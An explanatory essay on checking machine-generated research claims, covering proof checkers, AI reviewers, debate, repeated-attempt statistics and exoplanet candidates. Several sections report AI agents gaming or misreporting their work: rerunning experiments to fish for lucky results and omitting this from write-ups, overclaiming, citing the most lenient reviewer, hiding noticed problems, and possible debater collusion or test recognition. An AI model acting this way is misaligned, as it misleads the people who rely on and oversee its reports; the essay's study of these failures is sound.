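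But people have to make choices before they have a probability to report. In 2000, Heather Douglas pointed to studies of dioxin in which pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting too many tumours could lead to needless regulation, and counting too few could leave people exposed to a poison. Exoplanet probabilities depend on similar choices, such as whether a planet around a companion star counts as a false positive. Publishing probabilities is good practice, but users also need to know what counts as an error.

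### When is a check worth its cost?

Thomson gives an example of how the consequences affect what people may say. A person who put chicken in the icebox this morning does not need to look before telling a hungry friend that it is there. But if the friend would suffer a terrible loss if the chicken were gone, the person ought to get up and look. Thomson adds that people must also consider what the friend would lose by not acting on a true claim.

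The simplest version of this idea for a list is to accept a case without checking when

probability of error × loss from a wrong acceptance < cost of a check.

With a 1 percent chance of error and a check that costs 500 dollars, the limit is a loss of 500 / 0.01 = 50,000 dollars. An astronomer who would waste 10,000 dollars of telescope time on a false planet has an expected loss of 100 dollars and should skip the check. If the project costs 200,000 dollars, the expected loss is 2,000 dollars and the check is worthwhile. The limit changes quickly with the probability of error:

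| Probability that the case is false | Largest loss for which a 500-dollar check isn't worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 500,000 dollars |
| 1 percent | 50,000 dollars |
| 5 percent | 10,000 dollars |
| 20 percent | 2,500 dollars |

The limit on how much to risk has to be based on the probability of error for the individual case, not the average for its list, so it is lower for the weakest entries. If that probability is wrong, the limit will be wrong too. For example, K2-399 b had a stated error probability of 0.078 percent, which would have justified risking about 640,000 dollars, but the planet doesn't exist.

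The rule also assumes that the check catches every error. If it catches only 70 percent, it prevents less loss, and the limit rises from 50,000 to about 71,000 dollars. For many small planets around faint stars, no adequate check exists, so people have to decide whether to accept the planet or leave it as a candidate by weighing the expected loss from a false planet against what they would lose by not using a real one.

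Whether a case is worth checking depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose 100 laboratories rely on the same database entry, which has a 1 percent chance of being false, and each would lose 1,000 dollars if it were. Each laboratory has an expected loss of 10 dollars, so none has reason to pay 500 dollars for a check. Together they have an expected loss of 1,000 dollars, so one shared check is worthwhile. The maker of a public list should therefore check more than any single user would.

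The rule fails badly when errors occur together and people apply it one case at a time. Suppose a batch has 1,000 verdicts, each with a 1 percent chance of being false and a loss of 10,000 dollars if it is. The expected loss per case is 100 dollars, less than the 500 dollars a check costs, so nobody checks any of them. If the errors are independent, about ten verdicts will be false and the total loss will be near 100,000 dollars, far less than the 500,000 dollars it would cost to check them all.

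But suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a single fault has made all 1,000 false. The expected loss is still 100,000 dollars, but it now comes from a small chance of losing 10 million, which could ruin the people who relied on the batch. Checking any one case would reveal the fault. A 500-dollar check would therefore prevent an expected loss of 100,000 dollars, although someone following the case-by-case rule would not make it.

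The rule can also lead to a bad decision when a wrong acceptance can't be undone, because it leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose a mistake would cost 40,000 dollars, which is below the 50,000-dollar limit, and other people's research will settle the question within a year. If waiting costs 100 dollars, it is better than accepting now, which has an expected loss of 400 dollars. If people could reverse the decision as soon as the error came to light and lose only 5,000 dollars, accepting now would be better than waiting, because its expected loss would be 50 dollars.

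Unlike a false planet in an archive, which can be relabeled, an organ removed because of a misclassified genetic variant can't be restored. That loss is hard to value in money, and the patient who would suffer it usually doesn't decide whether to pay for a human check.

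## Can automatic checkers replace the human reader?

Checking a machine verdict by hand takes a lot of work, mainly because someone has to follow the whole case. Software can already do this reliably in mathematics. If it could do so in other fields, people would rarely have to choose between accepting a verdict unchecked and doing that work.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof as Lean code. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a program called the *kernel* tests whether each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The kernel should reject any step that doesn't follow, even if an AI system guessed it or a fault elsewhere in Lean garbled it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as a small trusted component that every proof has to pass. Readers therefore have to trust this one component,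 however long the proof is.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one, and a mistake can be easy to miss. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean using its "natural numbers", but these include zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

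People must also check which axioms a proof uses, because an author could declare a conjecture to be an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and a normal proof uses only three standard ones. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the official Lean Language Reference, treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For these, it recommends that someone write the statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement.

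Even a short statement can depend on long definitions. Many of these are in Mathlib, a library that experts have checked. But a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully.

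Some Lean code proves less than a reader might assume. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary.

A Lean proof also doesn't certify the written argument that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't match the written proof. Mathematicians can still rely on the formal theorem, but anyone who borrows a step from the written proof has to check it separately.

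### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, is that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The release was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

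The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that this proof proved Mathlib's statement, and several kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

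Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a further check run on university computers. All 175,187 files compiled, the proof used only the three standard axioms, and a second kernel accepted the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results the proof depends on. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version that proves the same statements in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels accepted this version.

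The Riemann hypothesis became an established finding before anyone had read every step of the proof. Mathematicians can cite it and build on it, but they don't yet understand why it is true. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the proof still depends on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

Until recently, formal proof was too slow for bulk use. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. In 2026, Anthropic's AI system produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

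### When the kernel is wrong

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. An independent kernel, nanoda, accepted it too. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel. Lean's developers fixed theirs within an hour of the report. The nanoda bug was already gone by then, but the false disproof had passed a week-old version of nanoda.

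In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that a second checker is worth the trouble. Paulson knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a deliberate search with an AI system had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence for using a second kernel, provided it is up to date.

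Lean's developers have since added kernels that come with their own proof of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision. The assurance is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Bugs could also remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so the developers translated it into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would now have to get past several quite different programs.

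### Why a planet can't have a Lean proof

Unlike a theorem, the claim that a particular star has a planet can't be derived from axioms and definitions. The proof checker Lean could verify that a false positive probability follows from given priors and likelihoods, but not that the priors are accurate or that the dip in brightness came from the target star. The dips attributed to K2-92b came from a neighbouring star, and proving the calculation correct would not have revealed this.

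The same is true of most claims about proteins, materials and AI systems. Software can check parts of them, such as arithmetic and units, but the rest needs new evidence or judgement. Developers therefore use language models to imitate a human reviewer, and only testing can show how well this works.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) took 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine learning preprints, all newer than the training data of the models tested. They made one clean copy of each paper and three copies with planted errors. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant and fell into four types: misreported citations, inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics, and general problems such as a conflict between methods and results.

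They tested 12 reviewing systems. One was their own, Skepthical, which runs code, checks equations with computer algebra and reads the cited papers. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that four of the systems found, with astrophysics first and machine learning second:

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
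| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence instruction | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |

The results depended heavily on the choice of model and instructions. With long instructions, Gemini's overall rate rose to 37 percent in astrophysics and 51 percent in machine learning. Skepthical probably led on astrophysics citations because it has to read the cited papers, which Claude Code could have downloaded but never did.

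Even the best systems miss many errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers each contain one error like those planted in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical would find 141 and miss 59 if it detected them at the same rate as the planted errors. Of the 859 papers in which it found no such error, 7 percent would still contain one. That is a useful improvement on the original 20 percent, but not enough to accept those papers unread.

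Zubeldia and colleagues measured the share of each system's flags on the clean copies that were clearly false. The share was below 10 percent for most systems, but it varied widely by type of flag. Across the leading systems, 30 percent of mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning were false, compared with 3 percent of flags about general problems. A reader should therefore expect a mathematics flag on a machine-learning paper to be wrong more often than right.

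Skepthical raised 106 flags, about seven per paper, on the 15 "clean" astrophysics papers, which had no planted errors. Only about three flags were clearly false, and many of the others pointed to real flaws. A flag alone therefore doesn't separate unreliable papers from reliable ones, and someone still has to decide which flaws matter.

These figures come mostly from machine judgements too. A panel of language models decided whether each review had found the planted error, and a person checked the panel's decisions for only one paper. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematics flags, which could favour Skepthical. The benchmark also leaves out novelty, missing controls and whether the experiments were adequate, so a reviewer could score 100 percent and still approve a paper whose experiment can't support its conclusion.

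### Searching for one fatal error

A specific objection is often easier to judge than a whole argument. An expert has to read all of a 40-page proof to decide whether it is correct, but may need only page 17 and a few definitions to decide whether that page divides by a number that could be zero.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use this difference to reduce the number of wrong solutions that experts have to read. Their method, OSVerify, has four steps:

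1. A language model splits a solution into halves and then quarters, and looks for errors in the whole and in each part.
2. For each proposed error, a model judges 16 times whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
3. The solution's score is the largest share of "serious" judgements that any one proposed error receives.
4. The program rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold, and experts read the solutions that remain.

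In the standard procedure, a model both finds the proposed errors and judges them. The method is "one-sided" because it first limits the share of valid solutions it rejects, for example to 5 percent, and then tries to reject as many invalid ones as possible. This makes sense when valid solutions are rare and rejecting one would be a serious loss.

Nie and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with known answers, which they hid from the program. They deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve. The comparison method, voting, asks the same model 16 times whether the whole solution is right. The table gives the share of invalid solutions rejected by gpt-oss-120b when the threshold let it reject at most 5 percent of valid ones:

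| Problems | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38 percent | 70 percent | 90 percent |
| Hard2Verify | 69 percent | 85 percent | 83 percent |
| Research-level (First Proof) | 36 percent | 58 percent | 62 percent |

On average, experts would have to read 46 percent fewer invalid solutions than with voting. After extra training, which taught the model to tell serious errors from minor or imaginary ones, they would have to read 57 percent fewer than with voting.

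The saving also depends on the base rate *b*. If *s* is the share of valid solutions that pass and *f* the share of invalid ones that pass, then

solutions read per valid one found = 1 + (1 − *b*)*f* / (*bs*).

The average number of solutions experts must read to find a valid one is 1 divided by the precision. Suppose 5 percent of research-level solutions are valid. Experts then read 20 solutions for each valid one without a filter, about 13.8 with voting, and about 9.4 with OSVerify. OSVerify cuts their reading by more than half, but only 11 percent of the solutions it passes are valid, so nobody could treat a pass as an established finding.

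The 5 percent limit is not guaranteed to hold for new problems either, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same valid solutions on which they measured the result. A user would have to set the threshold on a separate sample of valid solutions that resemble the new ones.

They also tried the method, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central mathematical problem. It found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions held after revision. The experts could check the specific errors it reported without searching whole papers. In another project, a problem-solving system used OSVerify to check its attempts at three open conjectures, and experts later confirmed the proofs that passed.

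A confirmed fatal error shows that a proof fails as written, but a search that finds none is much weaker evidence that the proof is correct, because it may have missed one.

### Debate and critique

In debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Researchers hope each side will expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to settle the points in dispute. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer without an opponent.

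*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half of them started with a false belief about the subject. Participants then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent. With consultancy, it went from 51 to 49 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

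The improvement is real, but people still chose the false statement more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weighted votes from groups of people did better, with accuracy rising from 46 to 65 percent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though the fall could be due to chance.

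*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain why results vary. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic may agree or disagree with it. This helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy.

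In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but people can test both conditions before relying on a critic. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

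Weaker judges may do better when the two models cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a format in which the models work through their differences step by step. This format improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3 percent on average compared with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

The main objection to all these methods is that a judge may be persuaded of a falsehood. Carro and colleagues found some evidence for this in panels of similar judges who discussed a case before deciding. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one, even when those with the correct answer had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also raises the possibility that advanced debaters could cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's errors.

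*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a way to calculate the risk of accepting a false claim when a person questions a single AI system. Its guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these happen at most 30 and 10 percent of the time, a false claim passes one round at most 40 percent of the time. Five independent rounds would reduce this to about 1 percent. But a person fooled once by a misleading argument may well be fooled again, so the rounds are unlikely to be independent. People also have to measure both rates on claims as persuasive as those they will face.

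### What each checker leaves for people to do

The checkers below run roughly from the strongest guarantee to the weakest:

| Checker | What a favourable result supports | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lean with several kernels | The formal statement is true, unless the checking software has a fault that all the checks miss | Read the statement, definitions and axioms |
| One-sided verification | The solution is more likely to be valid than before | Read each solution that passes |
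| AI peer reviewer | The paper probably has fewer errors of the tested types | Judge the flags, the experiments and the interpretation |
| Critique | The answer has survived objections, which means little if the critic is no better than the judge | Check each objection instead of trusting it |
| Debate | The judge is somewhat more likely to be right | Weigh both arguments and decide |

Only a proof checker lets people accept a case without examining the argument or estimating an error rate. The other methods can improve a batch, but people still need to check a random sample of the cases that passed to estimate how many errors remain. They can't reuse an error rate measured before filtering, because the remaining errors are the ones the checker is worst at finding.

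## Do the statistical guarantees hold when an AI makes the claims?

Astronomers can measure how often vespa misclassifies an eclipsing binary as a planet and expect the rate to hold, because stars don't adapt to the programs that classify them. But an AI system that writes research claims can adapt to the program that checks them. It can try again when the checker rejects a claim, and its developers may train it on the checker's approval. Either way, more false claims can pass even though the checker hasn't changed.

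### Twenty attempts at one claim

A checker with the same error rates as the program in the first worked example accepts 95 percent of true claims and 1 percent of false ones. If an AI system submits 1,000 claims, half of them true, about 1 percent of the accepted claims will be false.

Now suppose the system rewrites or reruns each claim 20 times and submits only the version with the highest score. If chance affects each score separately, a false claim fails only if all 20 versions fail. For *n* versions and a false positive rate *f*,

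chance that a false claim passes = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* at 1 percent and 20 versions, this is 18 percent.

| Versions tried per claim | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 5 | 1 percent |
| 5 | 500 | 25 | 5 percent |
| 20 | 500 | 91 | 15 percent |
| 100 | 500 | 317 | 39 percent |

With enough versions, the share approaches 50 percent, the same as before any checking. A reader can compensate by using a stricter threshold that only 0.05 percent of false versions pass, but to do so they have to know that there were 20 versions, not just see the winning one.

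Training can do similar damage without extra attempts. Suppose a checker always misses one kind of error, which appears in 1 percent of a system's false claims, and catches all other false claims. If developers reward the system whenever a claim passes, claims like those that passed become more common. Once half of the false claims contain the error the checker misses, the false positive rate has risen from 1 percent to 50 percent. Training also rewards true claims, so it may make the system more accurate overall. The result depends on whether the system learns more easily to make true claims or to make errors the checker misses.

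Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) have already trained a research agent, Faraday, on an automated judge's scores. Faraday uses coding programs to replicate published papers. They report that the judge agrees with human assessments of replication quality. People would need to measure that agreement on Faraday's work after the training, because training favours whatever the judge overrates.

### What agents left out of their write-ups

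The research group Epoch AI has found agents selecting lucky results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

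Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. Their transcripts show they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher, but it had probably seen the human paper in training and did not credit it.

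In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that an agent can also draw a broader conclusion than its evidence supports. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect unfamiliar data. When these failed, it concluded that no such method works, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

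The group searched the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had even dropped their more impressive claims when early results went against them. But the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of several AI reviewers, which is another way of making several attempts and reporting the best one. That reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the agents' built-in reviewer never did, and both agents cited the recommendation in their final reports.

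Only Epoch's agents searched for lucky results. This may have been because they had a number to improve, while the agents in the second study had readers to satisfy. This is a guess, since there were only three research problems and the models differed. The human reviewers in the second study also knew that an AI had written the papers.

Agents can also notice a problem and then leave it out of their conclusions, so someone who reads only the conclusions may not learn of it. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) identified this as a recurring failure in 203 life-science tasks, many with deliberate faults in the data or the analysis. Eight models earned perfect scores in 60.8 percent of evaluations that involved preparing data, 34.2 percent of those that involved verifying an analysis, and 0.6 percent of those that involved proposing hypotheses. A perfect score is a demanding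 standard, and the best model averaged 78 out of 100.

### Which assumptions fail, and what could restore them

Spot checks and conformal selection assume that checked and unchecked claims are alike. An AI system can violate this assumption without intending to deceive, for example if its developers trained it mainly on the kinds of claim that people usually check. People can restore the assumption by locking the whole batch against changes before drawing a random sample. This is the most dependable repair because the mathematics holds however the system produced the claims, but the checkers must still be able to recognize errors. If the system writes so persuasively that they miss half of its errors, finding none in a random sample of 300 supports an error rate below about 2 percent instead of 1 percent.

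The base rate can change whenever developers release a new model. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or had weakened substantially. An error rate is the same kind of finding, so people need to measure it again after each model change.

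Recalibrating on a new random sample works, but it takes a lot of checking because the rate may also differ between fields. In Huang and colleagues' tests, one model scored 100 out of 100 on preparing protein data and 3.5 on its weakest combination of field and task.

Corrections for repeated attempts need an accurate count of the attempts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers for peer review, report the acceptances and never disclose the failures. Epoch's test shows why the count should come from software that records every run rather than from the agent's own account. Such a log can be complete for one system, but it misses attempts that people make elsewhere. It is also hard to say how many independent attempts 20 similar runs should count as.

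Many tests also assume that the system can't detect when it is being checked. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they consider concealment "increasingly infeasible" with capable models. For written claims, concealment is unnecessary if the random draw comes after the claims are fixed. Even if the system has been told about the check, it can't predict which claims will be drawn and take extra care with only those.

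This doesn't work for a staged test of behaviour, such as whether an agent misuses a password, because the agent is still choosing what to do while the test runs. People can instead examine a random sample of records from its real work, but they will discover harmful behaviour only after it has happened.

### Making every test cost something

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values before it accepts anything. A research agent tests one hypothesis after another and may use each result to choose the next, so it needs an answer each time. *LORD*, short for "levels based on recent discovery", is a method by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari that sets a threshold for each hypothesis as it arrives. It treats the permitted error as a budget. Every test spends part of the budget, and every discovery earns some back:

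threshold for test *t* = *γ*ₜ*W*₀ + (*α* − *W*₀) × (sum of *γ*ₜ₋τ over earlier discoveries).

Here *α* is the target false discovery rate, *W*₀ is the starting budget, and *τ* is the number of the test that produced a discovery. The fractions *γ*₁, *γ*₂, … shrink and add up to 1, so they spread each part of the budget over all later tests.

Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, illustrates the method with an agent that tries five changes to a program for classifying wines. The target is 5 percent, the starting budget is 0.5 percent, and the p-values are invented:

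| Test | Change | p-value | LORD threshold | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different model type | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | yes |
| 2 | Rescaled measurements | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | no |
| 3 | Different penalty for complexity | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | yes |
| 4 | Another model type | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | no |
| 5 | Fewer measurements | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | no |

A fixed threshold of 0.05 would also have accepted the second change. The discoveries in tests 1 and 3 raise the threshold for the next test, and it falls again after a failure. If the first 99 tests produced no discovery, the hundredth would need a p-value below about 0.000002. An agent that tries everything hoping for a lucky result soon uses up almost all of its budget.

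LORD keeps the false discovery rate within the target if the p-values are valid and those of the false hypotheses are independent of the rest. Sargsyan's November 2025 design builds these conditions into the research software. The agent can't run a test without updating the budget. It writes code using one part of the data, and separate software then tests the result on data reserved for that hypothesis. The agent can try any number of versions on its own part without invalidating the final test, because the reserved data had no influence on which version it chose.

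In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, the design kept the false discovery rate near 1 percent, compared with 41 percent for a fixed threshold of 0.05. Sargsyan also built a sandbox that removes the reserved files from the environment where the agent's code runs. In tests, code inside the sandbox could not read the files even when given their exact location.

The protection is incomplete in practice. The main program doesn't yet use the sandbox, so the case studies relied on a weaker separation. No sandbox can hide data that the agent can get elsewhere, such as the wine data, which come with a common software library. Reserving fresh data for every hypothesis also takes a lot of data when there are thousands of hypotheses. LORD works only for claims with a valid p-value, so it can't test whether an agent has explained a real effect correctly.

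### False patterns in the behaviour of AI models

Safety researchers use AI agents to look for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as writing more than 100 words in over 20 percent of its summaries of famous novels. Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested earlier methods for doing this in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026). The average share of reported patterns that were false ranged from 40 to 95 percent, depending on the method. An agent can easily find a few striking examples and mistake them for a general tendency.

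The group's first remedy was to use half of the questions to find possible patterns and the other half to test them. The tests produce *e-values*, which are like payouts from a one-dollar bet against the assumption that there is no pattern. If that assumption is right, the expected payout is at most one dollar, so a large payout is evidence of a pattern. The guarantee for e-values holds however the errors are correlated, unlike the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee.

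The drawback is a much stricter standard. In the basic version, with 20 possible patterns and a target of 10 percent, accepting four patterns requires each to have an e-value of at least 50. Under one common way of converting p-values, that corresponds to a p-value of 0.0001, whereas the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would require only 0.02. In the experiments, a somewhat more lenient version kept the false discovery rate around the 10 percent target but found 36 percent fewer true patterns on average.

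The group then developed DISCO, which recovers some of that loss. The basic method requires people to fix the maximum number of patterns in advance, while DISCO uses the number tested. To keep the guarantee, DISCO shows the search agent only a broad range for the strength of each pattern's evidence when the agent chooses what to test next. DISCO found more true patterns than the comparable methods with the same guarantee.

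DISCO assumes that the model's answer to one question doesn't depend on earlier questions, which is true of a fixed model without memory. But such a model might still recognize test questions and answer them differently. The guarantee would still hold, but the patterns DISCO confirmed would describe only the model's behaviour in tests.

### Is convincing evidence losing its value?

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) apply the problem of repeated attempts to science as a whole. They argue that a result is evidence only to the extent that true claims look convincing more often than false ones. Generative AI makes false claims look convincing with almost no effort. "Phantom evidence" is their term for the difference between how unlikely a convincing false result seems and how unlikely it really is.

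In their illustrative example, an observer thinks that a system would produce a convincing result by chance once in a million times, but it does so once in 50 times because its outputs tend towards a few plausible patterns. True claims look convincing 90 percent of the time. The observer therefore believes that a convincing result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 900,000, but the correct factor is 45. If someone picks the best of 20 attempts, a false claim looks convincing 33 percent of the time and the factor falls to 2.7.

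If 10 percent of the claims in a field are true before testing, multiplying the odds by 45 makes a convincing claim 83 percent likely to be true, while multiplying them by 2.7 makes it only 23 percent likely. With more attempts, the probability falls back towards 10 percent. Better writing or sharper images can't raise it, because they add no information about the world.

False claims may then accumulate faster than people correct them. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 claims a month, 17 percent of them false, and its members correct all 170 false ones. If AI increased the number of claims tenfold and the false share to 77 percent, 7,700 false claims would appear each month. The field's members would have to correct about 45 times as many claims to keep up.

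The mathematics is sound, but Kamitani and Shirakawa chose the figures for illustration. They acknowledge that their way of counting a system's possible outputs favours their thesis more than other ways would. One of their few measured examples is also weak. Reviewers mistook 32 percent of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for genuine ones, which shows that they often couldn't recognize AI writing, not that they couldn't recognize false claims. The argument applies to claims that are accepted because they look convincing. It has much less force when someone checks a claim against new data or with a test that false claims can't easily pass.

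They recommend a good remedy, which is to run the whole procedure, including the selection of the best result, on data that contain no real effect. The share of results that still look convincing is the false positive rate. Kepler scientists similarly turned light curves upside down to count false alarms.

### Planet candidates found with OpenAI's tools

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *Searching for distant planets with Astra* described two amateur astronomers who had used its AI tools to search public telescope data. A Korean news report by 송 (2026), in *코덱스 쓴 아마추어 천문학자, NASA 자료서 외계행성 후보 찾았지만 확정은 아직 없다*, gives the details:

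| | Kevin Bond, with Codex | Ethan Byrd, with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Stars searched | About 100,000 | About 19 million |
| Result | More than 200 signals, 10 of them from known planets | 49 candidates in the first analysis |
| Passed to professionals | 2 signals, which an astronomer found again in the same data | 1 candidate submitted to the TESS team, 2 more waiting |
| New planets confirmed | 0 | 0 |

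Bond is an engineer at OpenAI, and Codex is the company's coding agent. One of Bond's two best signals could come from a planet about 2.4 times as wide as Earth that circles a small star every 13.8 days. Vishal Gajjar of the SETI Institute found both signals in a separate search. His detection makes a fault in Bond's program unlikely, but it can't exclude an eclipsing binary, because both searches used the same brightness measurements. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's Codex, Astra Help Astronomers Spot Possible Exoplanets* (2026) reported on 27 November that none of the new candidates was confirmed. Confirmation could take months or years.

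Bond's program found 10 known planets, which shows that it can detect real ones but not how many of its other signals are false. 송 notes that OpenAI's post gives no false positive rate. Bond also had Codex change the program repeatedly and test whether the results improved. If the same known planets guided those changes, finding them again is even weaker evidence, because the program may have been tuned to find them.

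A volunteer project called Wanderers, which also uses AI agents, shows how many promising signals can fail. By 30 November, it had searched 1,998 stars observed by TESS and ruled out all 23 strong repeating signals it found. None of 301 single dips passed its checks either. These results don't give an error rate for Bond's or Byrd's candidates, because the projects used different data and filters, but they are a good reason to keep calling them candidates, as OpenAI does.

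### Cheaper checks and claims that carry their own proof

AI also makes checking cheaper, which weakens the case for pessimism. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well language models find known errors in papers that evaluate government policies. In the eighteen months to February 2026, the share of errors found by the best models rose from about 30 percent to five in six. In July, one model found 99 percent. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. If this continues, corrections could keep up with claims.

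The 99 percent figure comes from test papers that each contained one error of a type the researchers had listed in advance. The researchers measured false alarms with an older model. A checker that misses 1 percent of errors has the same weakness as the checker in the first table. If a claimant can privately run 20 versions through it and submit the best one, up to 18 percent of false claims could pass. Cheap checkers therefore work best when the claimant can't consult them in advance or when software logs every use.

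For other claims, repeated attempts don't weaken the evidence. If a checker never accepts a false claim, *f* is zero, and so is the chance of a false acceptance after any number of attempts. A Lean proof is therefore just as strong if an AI system failed a million times before finding it, provided that the statement is the intended one and the checking software has no fault the system could exploit. The same is true of an input that crashes a program, because anyone can run the program on that input and confirm the crash.

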